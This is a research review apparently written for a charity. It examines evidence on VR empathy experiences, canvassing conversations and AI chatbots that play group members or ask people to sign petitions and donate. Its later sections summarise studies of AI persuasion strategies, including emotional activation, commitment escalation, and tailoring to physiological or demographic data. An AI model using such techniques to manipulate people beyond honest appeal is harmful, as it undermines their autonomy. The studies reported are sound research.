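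*Virtual reality's promise in fostering empathy and compassion* (Ohu, Schrier and colleagues, 2026) reports a second Nigerian trial, which should have been able to isolate the headset's effect. It assigned 377 pupils to one of four VR versions of ethnic discrimination, a written perspective-taking exercise or no intervention, and followed them up after two, four and six months. Watching the discrimination as a bystander produced the largest immediate gains (0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations), ahead of experiencing it in the victim's body. The abstract gives no other effects, and the researchers would probably have included a clear effect at six months if they had found one.

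The project's funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation, is less cautious, stating that specially designed VR experiences have effects lasting at least six months. That matches what Lansford and colleagues found for the game jam, but a charity planning a ten-minute booth shouldn't expect its effects to last as long.

| Study | Longest delay | Outcome | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branham | 5 days | Empathic concern, intention to donate | No separate result in the abstract |
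| Phillips and colleagues | 2 weeks | Empathy | Immediate rise gone, with or without a headset |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 month after a four-week programme | Prosocial behaviour, well-being | Benefits reported without figures |
| Herrera and colleagues | 8 weeks | Attitudes to homeless people | Headset group ahead of readers by a small, uncertain margin |
| Cogburn and colleagues | 14 weeks, after a course for everyone | Awareness of racism, empathy | Can't be separated from the effect of the course |
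| Lansford and colleagues | 6 months after a game jam | Empathy, compassion | Gains persisted |
| Ohu and colleagues | 6 months | Empathy, compassion | Only immediate effects in the abstract |

No study in the table clearly shows that a single session in a headset changed what people did weeks later.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Political scientists have followed people for months after a much simpler experience, a conversation with a stranger at the front door. An early study by LaCour and Green, published in *Science* in 2014, claimed that one conversation with a gay canvasser could change views on same-sex marriage for months. The journal retracted it the next year, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found its data too irregular to be believable.

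Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment in Miami, published in 2016 as *Durably reducing transphobia*. Canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes about a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They asked what the voter thought and listened without arguing. They also asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and whether that experience helped the voter understand what transgender people go through. Voters in the comparison group talked with canvassers about recycling.

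Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. Support for the law also rose, even after the researchers showed voters the other side's arguments. Canvassers who weren't transgender were also effective, so voters didn't need to meet a transgender person to change their views.

The effects in later work were smaller. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. In the first, canvassers' arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The improvement lasted at least four months.

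Those conversations combine several techniques, and *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), by the same researchers, tried to separate their effects. It found the most support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing what happened to someone in the other group. Asking voters to draw on similar experiences of their own seemed to add little. That fits the wider evidence that telling people to imagine another person's feelings barely increases their concern for that person.

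A purely imaginative exercise had only a short-term effect. *Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees* (2018), by Claire Adida, Adeline Lo and Melina Platas, reports a survey of more than 5,000 Americans just before the 2016 presidential election. People who were asked to imagine being a refugee were two to five percentage points more likely to write a supportive letter to the next president, but their attitudes didn't change. The letter is the closest parallel to the petition after *Becoming Homeless*, and the result suggests that people can sign a petition right after such an experience on a passing impulse.

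### What the lasting ones share

People in the doorstep experiments and the Lagos game jam heard someone else's story and had to put their own view into words, which a viewer in a headset rarely does. Explaining an opinion aloud may make it easier to remember and harder to drop. The Lagos pupils also spent far longer on the subject than anyone spends in a headset booth.

On this account, the charity has funded the wrong scene. In the flat, the visitor imagines being someone else, while in the shelter the visitor hears Ruth's story and can answer her, which is much closer to what the canvassers did. But canvassers are real people, and the stories they tell happened to someone. When people have talked to a chatbot that represents another social group, the effect has faded within a week.

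The difference between the headset and canvassing results may also be due to sample size. Only a study with thousands of people can reliably detect an effect of 0.08, though surveying the same people beforehand helps by reducing noise. Kalla and Broockman's three experiments reached 6,869 voters, all surveyed beforehand. Phillips and colleagues had 77 pupils at the end. Their study would almost certainly have missed a lasting effect of *Clouds Over Sidra* the same size as the canvassers'. The headset results are therefore stronger evidence against a large lasting effect than against a small one.

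And the doorstep studies have a gap of their own. Their long follow-ups measured what voters said in surveys, not how they treated anyone.

### A test that would convince

The charity could borrow most of its design from the Miami study. Broockman and Kalla first recruited voters to an opinion survey that had no visible connection with the canvassing, and later sent canvassers to their homes. When the same people answered further surveys, they had little reason to think of the conversation or to give the answer the canvasser would have liked. Participants in *Becoming Homeless*, by contrast, received three more emails from the researchers who had run the experience. Those emails may have kept participants thinking about homelessness, and the booth's visitors won't receive any.

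The charity would start with a panel of local residents who answer occasional questions about their area, including a few about homelessness. Some weeks later, it would invite them all to the shopping centre and randomly assign those who came to watch the story in a headset, the same scenes on a tablet, or a film about recycling in a headset. The recycling group would have the same outing and the same novelty, so comparing the other groups with it would show whether the story changed anything.

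After six months, a survey firm would use a single form with no charity logo to ask about bus routes, libraries and a proposed shelter. Panel members should agree at the start that some surveys may relate to events they have attended, and should learn afterwards which ones did.

Asking people beforehand also makes the test affordable. If answers at follow-up have a correlation of r with the earlier answers, and a share q of the people still reply, the number needed in each group is roughly

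n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / (g² × q)

Detecting a lasting effect of 0.2 would take about 290 people if the correlation is 0.7 and 70% still reply. Without the earlier survey, it would take about 560. Detecting an effect as small as the canvassers' 0.08 would take nearly 1,800, even with the earlier survey.

People who stop replying can make this comparison misleading. Suppose 100 people try the headset and 100 the tablet, and 70 from each group answer after six months. Among those who answer, 42 headset users (60%) and 35 tablet users (50%) support the shelter. If every missing headset user opposed the shelter and every missing tablet user supported it, the true figures would be 42% and 65%. That is an extreme case, but it shows why the charity must compare the drop-outs' first answers with everyone else's, and check whether the two groups lost different numbers or kinds of people.

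The most valuable outcome would be something people do without a researcher asking. Herrera told Stanford's press office that some participants emailed her long after the study to say they had become more involved, and that one had befriended a homeless person. The charity hopes for changes like these, but people whose interest had faded had no reason to write, and nobody knows how many of the readers also befriended someone.

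The charity's monthly payment records already track unprompted behaviour, and nobody can drop out of them. The charity should count payments across everyone it assigned to each group, including people who never gave. Suppose 66 of 1,000 headset visitors and 50 of 1,000 tablet visitors sign up. If 25 from each group are still paying a year later, the headset's 16 extra sign-ups will have raised some extra money in the meantime, but the headset will have created no more lasting supporters than the tablet.

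## What happens when an AI plays the other person

A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, whereas the canvassers in the doorstep experiments could talk to only one voter at a time. Researchers have begun to test whether chatbots can do a similar job. Nearly all the chatbot experiments use typed chat on an ordinary screen, so they are evidence about talking to Ruth but not about using the headset.

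### Setting up the character

A developer gets a language model to play Ruth by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the visitor never sees. Each time the visitor speaks, the software gives the model this prompt and the conversation so far, and the model generates a plausible continuation as Ruth's reply. It normally picks each word partly at random, so two visitors who ask the same question can get different answers.

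The prompt can be very short. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) began with a few sentences telling the model that it was an American consumer who identified as a Democrat (or a Republican) and should talk as normal people do. The prompt contained no political positions, so the model had to draw them from patterns in its training data.

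Their later studies used a longer prompt, which told the model to lead with stories, be warm and admit where its own side was wrong. If anyone asked, the model also had to say that it was a bot and had no family. A model playing Ruth, who talks about her daughter, couldn't follow that rule.

A film has one script, and a charity can check every line before anyone sees it. With Ruth, the charity can check the prompt and a sample of conversations, but not the conversation the next visitor will have. However, visitors can ask Ruth questions. Someone who believes that homeless people refuse help can say so and get a reply, whereas a film-maker has to guess the audience's objections. If the charity's interviews don't cover a question, though, the model may make up an answer.

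### Would people rather talk to a bot?

Lira Luttges and colleagues use the term "synthetic contact" for a conversation with a chatbot that represents another social group. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans in total. People often avoid talking to political opponents, so the first study tested whether they would be more willing to talk to a chatbot representing the other side.

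The 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute chat about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of writing about their own death. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the length of the writing task until the participant had no preference between the two. Participants had to go through with their final choice. The chat partner would be a live person for about half the participants and an AI for the rest.

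On average, people found the chat as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of writing about death when the partner was human, and 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. The difference is 0.34 standard deviations. (The paper reports Cohen's d, which is almost identical to Hedges' g in samples this large.)

Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that an AI partner halves the aversion, but this is truer of the averages than of most people. The medians were 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for an AI, so the typical participant disliked the two partners almost equally and found three minutes with either about as bad as three minutes of contemplating death. A minority who would go to great lengths to avoid a human opponent produced most of the gap in the averages. They may be the people such a project most needs to reach.

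### Warmer feelings from an inaccurate guide

In the second study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a bot playing a member of the other party about environmental policy. Before and after, they rated their warmth towards that party from 0 to 100. They also guessed how its typical member would answer six questions about green consumption, scored from 1 to 5 with higher scores for greener views. The researchers put the same questions to real members of each party and to the bots.

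| Average score for green views | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party guessed | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| What members really answered | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| What the bot answered | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Both bots expressed more extreme views than the voters they represented. Democrats could still learn from the Republican bot because their own guesses about Republicans' views were even further from the truth. Republicans' average guess about Democrats was closer to the truth than the Democratic bot was, but individual errors partly cancelled out in that average. A typical Republican was off by about 0.70 and the bot by 0.43, so many Republicans could still learn from it, and their guesses did improve slightly.

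The researchers conclude that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. That holds for the average learner, but someone who already knows the group well could come away with a less accurate picture. Checking whether Ruth teaches the charity's staff anything false would be a stricter test than trying her on the public.

Warmth rose by 4.3 points. About half the participants became warmer, and most of the others didn't change. This study had no comparison group, so the conversation may not account for the whole rise.

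The third study assigned 679 Democrats to spend ten minutes talking to a Republican bot about the environment, debating with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. Average warmth towards Republicans was then 29.2 after the Republican bot, 17.0 after the cats-or-dogs debate and 17.1 after the game. The Republican bot group was nearly 0.6 standard deviations warmer than either comparison group, and neither chatting to an AI nor passing the time can explain that difference.

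Two features of the design may have enlarged the effect. Only the people who talked to the Republican bot had to play a role, that of a non-partisan policy researcher who wanted to learn what Republicans think. Playing someone open-minded may make people more open-minded for a while. The researchers also excluded participants who switched browser tabs too often or finished suspiciously fast, which left 198 people in the Republican-bot group, compared with 244 and 237 in the other two. If the 753 recruits started in roughly equal groups, the Republican-bot group lost about a fifth of its members and the others lost 6% or less. People who disliked the conversation may have been the most likely to switch tabs and be excluded.

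### Choosing to meet a real opponent

Warmth ratings measure feelings, so the fourth study tested behavior. In it, 1,069 members of both parties spent five minutes either discussing immigration with an opposing-party bot or talking to the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they picked.

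Of those who had talked to the political bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The odds ratio is 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.71, so the true effect could be very small. This is roughly 0.16 standard deviations, close to the average effect of 0.14 on behaviour after headset experiences, though the behaviours are very different. Agreeing to a short chat when the alternative is thinking about dying is weak evidence of how someone treats their opponents.

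The two bots also differed in manner, although the paper describes them as following the same politeness norms and differing only in topic. In the published prompts, the political bot had to be warm, curious and fair, while the pet bot had to probe the user's case and find points to argue about. Some people in the comparison group may have been tired of arguing by the time they made their choice. A friendly chat about pets would have been a better test.

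### A week later

In the fifth study, immediately after a five-minute chat, Democrats who had talked to a Republican bot were 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than those who had argued about pets (d = 0.46). Among the 924 of 1,104 participants who answered again a week later, the gap was 1.03 points (d = 0.05), which was not statistically significant.

Lira Luttges and colleagues nevertheless argue that part of the effect remained. Many people had rated Republicans at or near zero, which distorts an ordinary comparison of averages, so the researchers also compared people's rank order. By that measure, about a fifth of the original effect remained, and it was statistically significant. When they combined this study with a one-week follow-up of the third study, the remaining effect across 1,467 people was 0.12, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.23.

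The combined figure is probably a little high because the pooled analysis couldn't adjust for participants' initial warmth, which the third study hadn't measured. In the fifth study, this adjustment cuts the one-week estimate from 0.11 to 0.05. The pooled effect was larger among the more extreme half of participants (0.26), but the fifth study's preregistered test found no significant difference by extremity.

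The remaining effect of about 0.1 may still be worthwhile. It is similar to the 0.08 effect that Kalla and Broockman's canvassers still had after four months. But the bots' effect had shrunk that far in seven days, and nobody has measured it at four months. Because people can talk to a bot again whenever they like, it is reasonable to hope that repeated conversations could build up a lasting effect, but the researchers haven't tested this.

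### Information or friendliness?

To find out what set the political bots apart, the researchers had another language model score 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5. The largest difference was in how far the bot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented, for example by saying that Republicans can care about the environment. Political bots averaged 2.83 on this measure and pet bots 1.33. Differences in friendliness were much smaller, from almost nothing in the third study to about half a point in the fourth, and the political bots didn't give more detail than the pet bots.

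Much of this result comes from the scoring rules. They gave the lowest mark to any conversation in which the bot represented no social group, so a bot that talked only about cats and dogs was bound to score badly. The third study offers better evidence. Its scoring model rated the Republican bot slightly less empathic than the pet bot and about as friendly, so extra friendliness can't explain why the Republican bot was the one that made people warmer.

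Correcting stereotypes may not explain the increase in warmth. In the second study, Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans became warmer too, but for them the two changes were unrelated. To find out, researchers would have to vary the information and the friendliness separately.

If the effect comes mostly from information, a page of text might work as well as a conversation. None of the five studies included a group that only read what the bot would have told them.

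### The same material on paper

A much smaller experiment did include such a group. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built an agent to speak for Chinese students in Japan. Unlike the political bots, it drew on real people. Three Chinese students introduced themselves, discussed how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory and wrote an action plan. The researchers put all of this, with an anonymised transcript, into the agent's prompt. The agent had to disagree with proposals that contradicted the material and warn users when it was guessing.

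Seventeen Japanese students then worked on the same dormitory problem in small groups. Nine consulted GroupEnvoy for half an hour, and eight spent the time with a document containing the same material and a summary of the discussion. All the students rated themselves before and after on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | GroupEnvoy, before | GroupEnvoy, after | Document, before | Document, after |
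|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about contact | 5.30 | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| Understanding of the other group's view | 2.54 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Intention to meet Chinese students | 4.81 | 5.52 | 4.92 | 5.62 |

Across both groups, seven of the eight measures improved significantly, but the GroupEnvoy users did not improve significantly more than the readers on any of them. Hata and colleagues see promise in the GroupEnvoy users' larger changes in anxiety and understanding, and suggest that the study was too small to confirm them. The study was small, but the GroupEnvoy users also started out more anxious and less confident in their understanding, so they had more room to improve by chance. They finished no better off than the readers on either measure.

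The interviews suggest one drawback of letting an AI speak for people. Several GroupEnvoy users saw it as a spokesperson for a group and didn't think much about the individual students, while most of the readers could picture them. One user said she let GroupEnvoy take the Chinese students' perspective instead of trying to do so herself. Hata and colleagues worry that this makes any change shallower. The loss may be smaller than they fear, since telling people to imagine someone's feelings barely increases their concern.

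GroupEnvoy was fairly faithful to its sources. Two of the Chinese students checked its 30 replies, and one judged 29 of them, the other 28, to be things they had said or would agree with. The errors included mixing up the students' life stories. Ruth is clearly at risk of the same error because the charity built her from several people's interviews.

### Does talking to an AI make people help?

Neither of these projects measured help for the group in question. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) did, although its chatbot didn't play an immigrant. Over five rounds of conversation, the chatbot argued for a way of thinking about immigrants from Latin America to white Americans who weren't Latin American. With some participants it stressed that everyone in the country shares an American identity, with others that people can be both American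 and Latin American, and with a third set that the groups are separate. A comparison group talked about technology.

Among the 658 participants, both inclusive arguments reduced the tendency to see immigrants as a separate group by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the technology group. The argument for separateness had no measurable effect, which is mildly reassuring about misuse.

The chats mostly had no significant effect on helping. Afterwards, participants could leave their email address to hear from three organisations that support immigrants. They signed up for an average of 0.30 organisations after the shared-identity chat, 0.31 after the dual-identity chat and 0.27 after the chat about technology, and the differences were far from significant. Willingness to give money or goods didn't change significantly either.

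Participants were more willing to act, for example by signing petitions, after the shared-identity chat than after the technology chat (d = 0.24, p = 0.032). This difference could easily be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among nine such comparisons and the overall test across the four groups was not significant (p = 0.165).

Jeboda and colleagues' exclusions add to the doubt. They had planned to drop anyone who couldn't say what the chatbot had mostly talked about, but 65% of the shared-identity group failed that check, often because they thought the chatbot had argued for dual identities. The researchers loosened the rule for this group and still excluded 35% of it, compared with 2% of the technology group. The people who remained had at least taken in a message of inclusion and may have been more receptive to it from the start, so even the shift in how they saw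 immigrants may be partly due to the exclusions.

An AI can also tell someone else's story in the third person. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 60 people talk to a physical robot or a voice chatbot about Katie Banks, a fictional woman in need of donations. Both used a language model that spoke in either an empathetic or a neutral tone. Neither the robot body nor the tone significantly affected how many hours people were willing to volunteer to help Katie. With about 30 people in each group compared, the experiment could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or more.

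### A synthetic voice and body

In the booth, Ruth also needs a voice and a body. Du, Keegan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Synthetically Expressive* with 219 people, 105 using a headset and 114 using a screen. Each person watched a virtual character give three one-minute monologues, one happy, one neutral and one sad. Depending on the group, the voice came from a recorded actor or a speech generator, and the gestures came from motion capture or a generative model.

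Participants reported less cognitive empathy for the fully synthetic character than for characters with a natural voice, whether the gestures were natural or synthetic. Emotional empathy and compassion didn't differ significantly between versions. The cognitive empathy result combines headset and screen users, so it doesn't show that synthetic characters do worse in VR. But headset users noticed a wider gap between natural and synthetic gestures than screen users did when they judged how well the gestures matched the speech.

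Headset users also reported more empathy overall than screen users. But for the sad monologue, the closest of the three to Ruth's story, they reported no more cognitive empathy or compassion, perhaps because those scores were already high. The comparison is rough because the headset users came to a laboratory while the screen users took part on their own computers.

Du and colleagues could not control the emotional tone of their speech generator, and they animated only the characters' lips and eyelids. A newer system with an expressive voice and face might close the gap. The characters also recited fixed speeches, so the experiment didn't test whether a synthetic voice matters less when the character is answering the visitor's own question. If the charity used an actor's recording instead, the voice would sound better, but the character couldn't answer questions.

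### Generating the scene

Building the flat and the shelter is getting easier. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates photorealistic places from text and images, and users can explore them in real time and change them as they go by typing what they want. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported at the launch in October that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time model of this kind to generate sound as well. In November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the model's release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan.

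A Genie 4 experience lasts about two minutes at most, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). That is twice its predecessor's limit but too short for the visitor's six minutes in the flat.

A charity could instead generate the flat once and keep it. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) makes 3D scenes from text, images, video or a rough layout, and exports them as files that other software can use. Staff could walk through the scene and correct it before any visitor saw it. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) describes a service that, since January, has also let developers generate new scenes on demand inside their own products. The flat could then resemble each visitor's own home, but no staff member would have checked it.

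### What nobody has measured

A short search turns up only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 in which generative AI runs the characters or the story of such an experience, and they are mostly about something other than moral conduct. *Can Code Outlove Blood?* (2025) puts users in VR with AI-driven characters to help users reflect on verbal abuse by parents. Users take part in a conflict in the first person and also watch it as observers.

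*A Day in Their Shoes* (2025) aims to change attitudes by having a language model lead the user through the working day of someone in a stigmatised job, but it is text-based interactive fiction rather than VR. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) puts AI agents in VR and studies how empathic, human or eerie they seem to the user, but an agent can seem very empathic without making the user care about anyone else.

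Researchers are still working out what to build. For *The Missing Link of XR*, Pai, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2026) brought together 27 experts to plan immersive technology around empathy. They describe the result as a conceptual framework, not a validated system.

There is no good evidence yet on whether people treat anyone differently after meeting an AI character in a headset. The gain from a headset can't simply be added to the gain from a chatbot, because the two could work against each other. Lira Luttges and colleagues think people listen to a political bot partly because no person is there to judge them. A headset is supposed to make a character like Ruth feel like a person in the room, which could bring back the discomfort of being judged.

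The charity could test the combination with four groups of visitors, who would use either a headset or a tablet and meet either the live Ruth or a recording of her telling the same story. To learn whether the live Ruth adds more in the headset than on the tablet, it would have to compare the difference between live and recorded versions across the two devices, which takes far more people than comparing two groups. Detecting an extra effect of 0.2 would take about 785 visitors in each group, or 3,140 in all.

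## What happens when an AI asks people to act

Ruth's scene ends with a request for ten pounds a month, and in several large experiments an AI has asked people for signatures or money in a typed conversation. As with most chatbot studies, the charity can't learn from these experiments what a headset would add. They do show how much an AI can get people to do with words alone, and whether a vivid, emotional appeal persuades people to do more than a plain one.

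### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A language model spent about seven minutes trying to get the participant to sign one of them, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate site, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button.

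The AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. People who went through *Becoming Homeless* in a headset were 21 points more likely to sign a petition than people who read a story, but those readers had also spent 15 minutes on homelessness, whereas the control group in the AI experiments had talked about something else. Neither AI experiment included a group that read a leaflet about the petition, so some of the effect may come from spending seven minutes on the cause and being asked to sign.

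The effects were smaller when helping took money or effort. In the first experiment, participants gave 8p more out of a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the AI increased their clicks by 2.3. The increase in clicks was no longer significant with the child poverty petition excluded.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the chat. In the second experiment, support rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, although signing rose by almost 20 points.

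Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the versions of the chat that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05. Across the eight versions in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but both are imprecise because there were so few versions (the 95% intervals are about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8). The correlations also compare versions of the chat, not people, so someone whose opinion moved may still have been more likely to sign.

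The effect of giving people facts is better evidence that opinions and signing don't always change together. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, yet both approaches raised signing by 12 or 13 points. Across versions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but only weakly with the change in signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

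### Eight ways of asking

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Extra signatures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
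| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images, perspective-taking and talk of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person picture how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Give facts about what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
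| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Emotional activation is the closest text equivalent of the charity's flat. It beat plain facts about the issue by at most 4.4 points, and several unemotional strategies did as well or better. Participants generally reported the experience their strategy was meant to produce, so the emotional version probably did stir them, but it didn't get many more people to sign than plain facts did.

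Issue information had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. The eight strategies' effects on opinions ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but all of them produced a good number of signatures. They shared many features, including a persistent partner and a clear request, and these may have mattered more than the style of argument.

### Who signs

The chats changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Someone who already objects to the way farmers keep pigs has no opinion to change, but may never have got round to signing anything. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters had reached the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the difference. The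 analysis was exploratory, so the finding still needs a planned test.

If the booth's visitors are already sympathetic, Ruth could sign up many of them without changing anyone's opinion of homeless people. That would be fine for raising money, but when the council proposes a shelter, the charity will need to persuade the people who oppose it. The facts that drew the fewest signatures might be the most useful thing Ruth could offer them.

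### Against professional fundraisers

The last of four experiments in the revised version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with professional fundraisers in seeking donations to Save the Children. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI that discussed something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

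Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 14.7p gap (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The AI got slightly more people to give than the canvassers did (6 percentage points), and those who gave also gave about 13p more. In the headset experiments by Kristofferson and colleagues, by contrast, more people gave but the average donor gave about the same.

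The researchers had told the AI to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants still rated it above the canvassers for arousing emotion and for empathy. They rated it higher on all seven persuasion mechanisms the researchers asked about, which may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The experiment shows that an AI can raise money without a tragic story. Ruth could, for example, explain how many nights in the shelter ten pounds pays for. But the experiment can't show whether facts about impact raise more money than feelings do, because no group received an emotional appeal from the same AI.

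However, typing isn't a canvasser's strength. In the paper's experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. They didn't slow the AI down in the donation experiment, so its lead there may also depend on speed. Ruth would lose that advantage if she spoke aloud, because 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. She would have time for two such replies in the shelter.

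### Emotion, voices and faces

Some experiments vary how emotional or lifelike the AI is. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight charity chatbots, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbots' overall personalities had no significant effect on donation decisions. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and trusted it less, but tended to donate more. Only about 180 people heard each style, such as emotional or rational, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

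Emotion may be a disadvantage when the aim is to change opinions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which emotionally framed AI messages appeared less persuasive than reasoned ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The same paper cites large studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text and good listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

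In one experiment, giving an AI a voice and a face did make it more persuasive. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with an animated character, a typed chat or no conversation. The character was a beluga whale, a likeness of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson, or an ordinary woman. People who spoke with any of the four characters chose more sustainable products in an on-screen shopping task than people who had a typed chat or no conversation. The fairest comparison is between the ordinary woman and the typed chatbot, because both had a neutral personality and the same facts.

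But nobody bought anything, and the voice, the picture and the chance to speak were tested only together. The typed chatbot was also a weak comparison. The characters' estimated advantage over it (0.40 to 0.60) was almost the same as over no conversation (0.40 to 0.61), so the typed chat must have had almost no effect. The result therefore can't show what a face would add to a typed appeal that works.

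A headset can also give the AI information that a keyboard can't. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a headset and spoke with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupils. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and in 26% of the others. However, the chatbot received the data together with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions. It also measured opinions, not actions, and participants saw no character.

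### Short written appeals

Most charity appeals don't involve a conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested social media posts for six cancer charities in two preregistered experiments with 1,300 Americans. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts each participant saw, and people wrote the rest. Participants could split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

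In the first experiment, students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. An AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and a human one 12.7%. In the second, ordinary Americans competed for a prize by writing the most effective posts, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but even the larger one is less than a third of a cent. Because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, the experiments show which posts people preferred, not whether AI writing would increase the total.

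Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but they raised more in the second (13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1%). Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were writing for their own demographic group. That can't explain any improvement in the AI's posts, which were the same in both experiments. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader reduced donations in the first experiment and did about as well as generic ones in the second.

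*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a much larger study of political opinions, with more than 42,000 participants, in which tailoring also made little difference. The charity therefore has little reason to expect much from having Ruth guess at a visitor's background. A wrong guess, such as talking warmly about motherhood to someone who has no children, could do more harm than a general remark.

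### Following an AI's moral advice

An AI can also influence how people act by telling them what they ought to do. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale.

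The same advice influenced participants equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a philosopher. In a second experiment, an AI that had just given people useless advice on other problems influenced them as much as one that had given good advice.

In the third experiment, with 663 people, the AI recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as a claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. With no reasons, people moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, but the difference was not significant. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

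Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong. The results fit that conclusion, but participants could easily have thought of the sensible reasons themselves, such as the usefulness of an extra $100. A reason new to them might have had more effect. Participants were also judging what someone else should do, and none had to give up any money. Still, if people often go along with a recommendation because it seems good enough, some visitors might sign up mainly because Ruth asked, which would help explain why people signed up in response to all eight strategies, even though the strategies were quite different.

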